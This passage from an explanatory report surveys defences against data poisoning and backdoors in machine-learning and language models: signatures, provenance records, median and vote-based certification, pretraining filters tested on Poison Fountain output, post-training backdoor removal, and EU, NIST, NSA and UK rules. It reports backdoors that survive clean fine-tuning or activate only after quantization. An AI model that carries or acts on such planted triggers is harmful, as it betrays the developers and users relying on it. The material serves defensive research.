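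Hashes and delays can't show that the original material was sound. If an image was already poisoned when the maintainers listed it, the recorded hash will match the poisoned image. Carlini and colleagues' defences rely on an honest maintainer and a clean original list. An archive of the whole web, such as Common Crawl, has no trusted original to compare it against.

### Signatures, provenance and access

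A digital signature, which anyone can check with a public key, shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since. Alice's authentication code would not suit a public dataset or model, because every user would need the secret key to check the code and could then use that key to forge one.

A valid signature doesn't show that a model is safe. The publisher may have trained it on poisoned data without knowing, or may be the attacker. A model designed to misbehave only after compilation or quantization would also pass the signature check, because the signature covers the published file, not the version the customer runs.

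Provenance records help developers decide how far to trust each document. Graf and colleagues suggest separating readers' comments from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing successive copies of a page to see what outsiders have added. Carlini and colleagues consider accepting a caption for an image only if it appears on many websites, which would force an attacker to control many sites. But these rules would also discard a lot of legitimate material, especially on subjects few websites cover.

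Provenance records also help after an attack. If investigators trace a failure to one website, a developer with good records can find everything else that came from that site. A list of hashes of known poisoned documents would be less useful against a service like Poison Fountain, which rarely serves the same document twice.

Inside a company, access controls can stop most employees from changing the training data, code or weights, but not those whose job is to change them. To guard against those employees, the company needs a second person to review each change and a log that the person making the change can't edit. The same review may catch an accidental bug in the loss function.

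### Medians and votes

Some training methods limit how much harm any one example can do. The spam filter described earlier set its threshold using averages, and 20 planted messages with very high scores moved the threshold from 5 to 6.5. Suppose it uses medians instead, and the scores of the 100 legitimate messages are spread evenly from 0 to 4. The same 20 messages then move the legitimate median from 2 to 2.4 and the threshold from 5 to only 5.2. A planted message that scores 305 has no more effect than one that scores 5, because only the number of messages above the median matters.

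The protection fails when the attacker supplies more than half of the messages with a given label, because the median is then one of the attacker's scores. Medians also give no particular protection against backdoors, which don't need to shift the median to work.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced a method that also defends against backdoors. It divides the training data into separate shards, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. The content of each example determines its shard, so adding one example doesn't move any of the others.

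Suppose 35 of 50 models read a sign as "stop" and 15 read it as "speed limit". Each planted example enters only one shard, so it can change at most one vote. The number of added or removed examples that cannot change the result is

(35 − 15 − 1)/2 = 9.5, rounded down to 9

At worst, nine such examples change a 35–15 vote to 26–24, and a tenth could produce a tie. Altering an existing example removes the old version and adds a new one, perhaps to a different shard, so it counts as two changes and the guarantee covers only four altered examples. The guarantee holds regardless of what the examples contain or how much the attacker knows.

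The defence lowers accuracy because each model learns from a small part of the data. The table's last column gives the number of added or removed examples at which half of the test images are still guaranteed a correct answer.

| Dataset | Training images | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Additions or removals covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
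| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

Using more models allows a larger margin in the vote, but each model becomes less accurate, and beyond some point the guarantee shrinks too. On CIFAR-10, where an ordinary network gets more than 90% right, a vote among 50 models is about 20 percentage points less accurate but protects against nine examples in 50,000.

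The method works much better if the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn general features from all the images and use only the labels in its own shard. With 250 models, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.3%, and the predictions for half of the test images were guaranteed to withstand 124 changed labels. In the theory of malicious noise, too, trustworthy inputs are useful when the labels are suspect.

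Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tried the method on 1.28 million shrunken ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories. Accuracy fell from 52.5% with a single model to 35.9% with three and 18.3% with 16. Total training time also fell, because they made each model smaller, but 16 models took about eight times as long as one to classify the test images in small batches.

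Voting sometimes helped well beyond its guarantee. Wang and Feizi added 1,281 images with a tiny trigger to the training data, which made a single network give the attacker's answer 67.4% of the time. With seven models voting, that fell to 1.9%, because each model was trained on too few of the planted images to learn the trigger. But with a larger trigger, the same number of images produced the attacker's answer 99% of the time, even with 16 models.

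### Voting and language models

Voting is harder to apply to text than to images. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so a guarantee for the tenth token is useless if the attacker can change the second. Some changes an attacker may make are also harmless, such as replacing "You should" with "To do this", so a guarantee that no word will change is stricter than most users need.

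Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, distinguish between two guarantees. Stability means that an attacker can't change any token in the answer. Validity means that an attacker can't make the model produce a particular harmful word or phrase. They calculate how many examples an attacker would have to change to shift enough votes from every competing token to the harmful one.

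They applied this to post-training data. In tests with actual backdoors, voting cut the attacks' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. They could also guarantee that an agent's tool calls would be valid when an attacker changed up to 0.5% of the dataset. Fine-tuning on examples was much easier to protect than training on people's preferences. The main drawback is that every model in the group has to run each time the system answers.

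Pretraining would need far more models. Even if every model votes for the right answer, a guarantee against 250 added documents requires at least 501 models. Souly and colleagues' largest training run used 260 billion tokens, so each of the 501 models would get about 520 million. At their ratio of 20 tokens per weight, that is enough data for a model with 26 million weights, and voting among models that small would not produce writing like that of the 13-billion-weight model they trained.

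### What filters remove

Developers filter web text before pretraining, mainly to improve its quality. Zhang and colleagues tested whether these filters also remove material with deliberate errors. In a sample of Poison Fountain's output, human reviewers found at least one defect in 66.5% of the code documents and 69.6% of the text documents. The defects included false facts, broken logic and calls to functions that don't exist.

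The researchers then ran the service's code through the filters that the developers of StarCoder2, an open coding model, had used. The filters kept 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. They checked whether the code was well formed but not whether it was correct, and 65.2% of the reviewed documents that got through were defective, almost the same share as before.

For text, the result depended on the filters. The table shows how much of each kind of material survived three published sets.

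| Material | FineWeb filters | C4 filters | DCLM filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

The DCLM filters removed real documentation as thoroughly as they removed Poison Fountain text, so they are a weaker defence than they may appear. Most of the rejected Poison Fountain text broke the rule that most words must contain a letter. Technical writing often breaks it too, because it is full of numbers and symbols. Unfiltered pages did worse than the poison in two columns, partly because only 28.1% of them were in English.

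Zhang and colleagues asked six language models to judge whether documents were correct, giving them the same instructions as the human reviewers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with the human verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, compared with 0.92 among the reviewers.

The study also found some of this material in sources of training data. Besides the 14 Poison Fountain documents in Common Crawl, the team found one page from a crawler trap in FineWeb, a widely used training dataset. Common Crawl also held 4,353 distinct documents from two sites run by the developer of another crawler trap. Poison Fountain aims to cause general damage to language models, but 14 documents are far too few to do that.

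Filters designed to catch poison do better, but they have to remove nearly all of it. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026) tested one on recordings of spoken commands. The filter usually removed more than 98% of the poisoned recordings and never more than 8% of the clean ones. But even when it removed 99% of the poisoned recordings, 54 remained, and a few dozen were enough to sharply increase the attack's success rate. The model's accuracy stayed at about 94.7%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the attack.

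For language models, the share of an attacker's documents that a filter must remove depends on how many the attacker can publish. Hu and colleagues' main attack used about 500,000 documents. A filter would have to remove 99.5% of them to leave 2,500, the number at which their rare trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts. They think this will be difficult, because their most effective documents read like ordinary technical writing. A filter that removes 90% would still help, because the attacker would have to publish ten times as many documents to get the same number through.

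A defence can also work much better against some attacks than others. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for data that pairs images with text. After filtering, all but two of the tested attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time. One of those two still succeeded 39.2% of the time, and the other's success rate rose from 93.1% to 94.0%. An attacker who knew that a developer used this filter would choose that last attack.

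### Removing a backdoor after training

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, note that defences applied after training usually need access to the weights and a small set of clean data. The simplest defence is to continue training on clean data, which developers do anyway in post-training. How well this works depends on what the attacker planted. In Graf and colleagues' two largest models, clean fine-tuning left less than 15% of a planted preference for one company over another. But in Hu and colleagues' largest model, the backdoor with the natural trigger still worked on more than 90% of prompts after clean post-training.

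*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found similarly mixed results in earlier work. In one experiment, fine-tuning on clean examples completely removed a backdoor triggered by any news headline from after a certain date. Other backdoors survived several kinds of fine-tuning. Developers who don't know whether their model has a backdoor can't tell which result to expect.

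More aggressive methods can leave the model too inaccurate to use. *BadCLIP++* (2026) tested a backdoor in a model that matches images to text. A training method designed to resist poisoning cut the attack's success rate to 0.37%, but it also cut accuracy on ordinary images to between 15% and 20%.

Other methods reset suspicious weights, either to zero or to the values in a clean model. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) points out that this can delete weights the model needs, and that the developer may not have a clean model to copy from. Some methods for language models also require the developer to know which behaviour the attacker targeted. The paper proposes training a model to ignore triggers in general, so the developer doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger or aim.

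Retraining from random weights with clean data and tools is still the most reliable remedy, but for a large model it is also the most expensive. Developers also need to know which data was bad, so good provenance records can be more useful after an attack than a removal method.

### What laws and standards require

The European Union's AI Act treats accidents and attacks separately in Article 15, which covers high-risk AI systems such as those that screen job applicants. The article's fourth paragraph requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and suggests redundancy, including backups and fail-safe plans. The fifth requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and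 inputs designed to cause mistakes.

This division makes sense, because a backup copy of a poisoned model is also poisoned. But the phrase "unauthorised third parties" doesn't describe some attackers well. An employee who sabotages training is not a third party, and someone who posts false text on a public website may be allowed to post there. The sentence on data poisoning is broader because it doesn't specify who attacks the training data.

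The Act's original text applied these requirements from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses it lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. The current consolidated text gives the dates that now apply. The most capable general-purpose models come under Article 55, which has required "adequate" cybersecurity since August 2025 but doesn't list particular attacks.

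Technical standards follow the same division. The Commission asked European standards bodies to write detailed specifications for the Act, with separate ones for robustness and cybersecurity. In the United States, NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework lists safety and security as separate characteristics of a trustworthy system. Qi and colleagues note that the framework refers developers to fields such as transport and healthcare for safety, and to NIST's own cybersecurity framework for security.

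The NSA's 2025 guidance on AI data treats poisoned data and data drift, which is accidental, as separate risks. It recommends provenance records, access controls, quantum-resistant digital signatures, and hashes to check whether data has changed in storage or transit.

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) tells developers to publish hashes of the model components they share. It also tells them to record the web address of public training data and the date and time they collected it, because they may discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. ETSI, a European standards body, later used the code as the basis for its standard EN 304 223.
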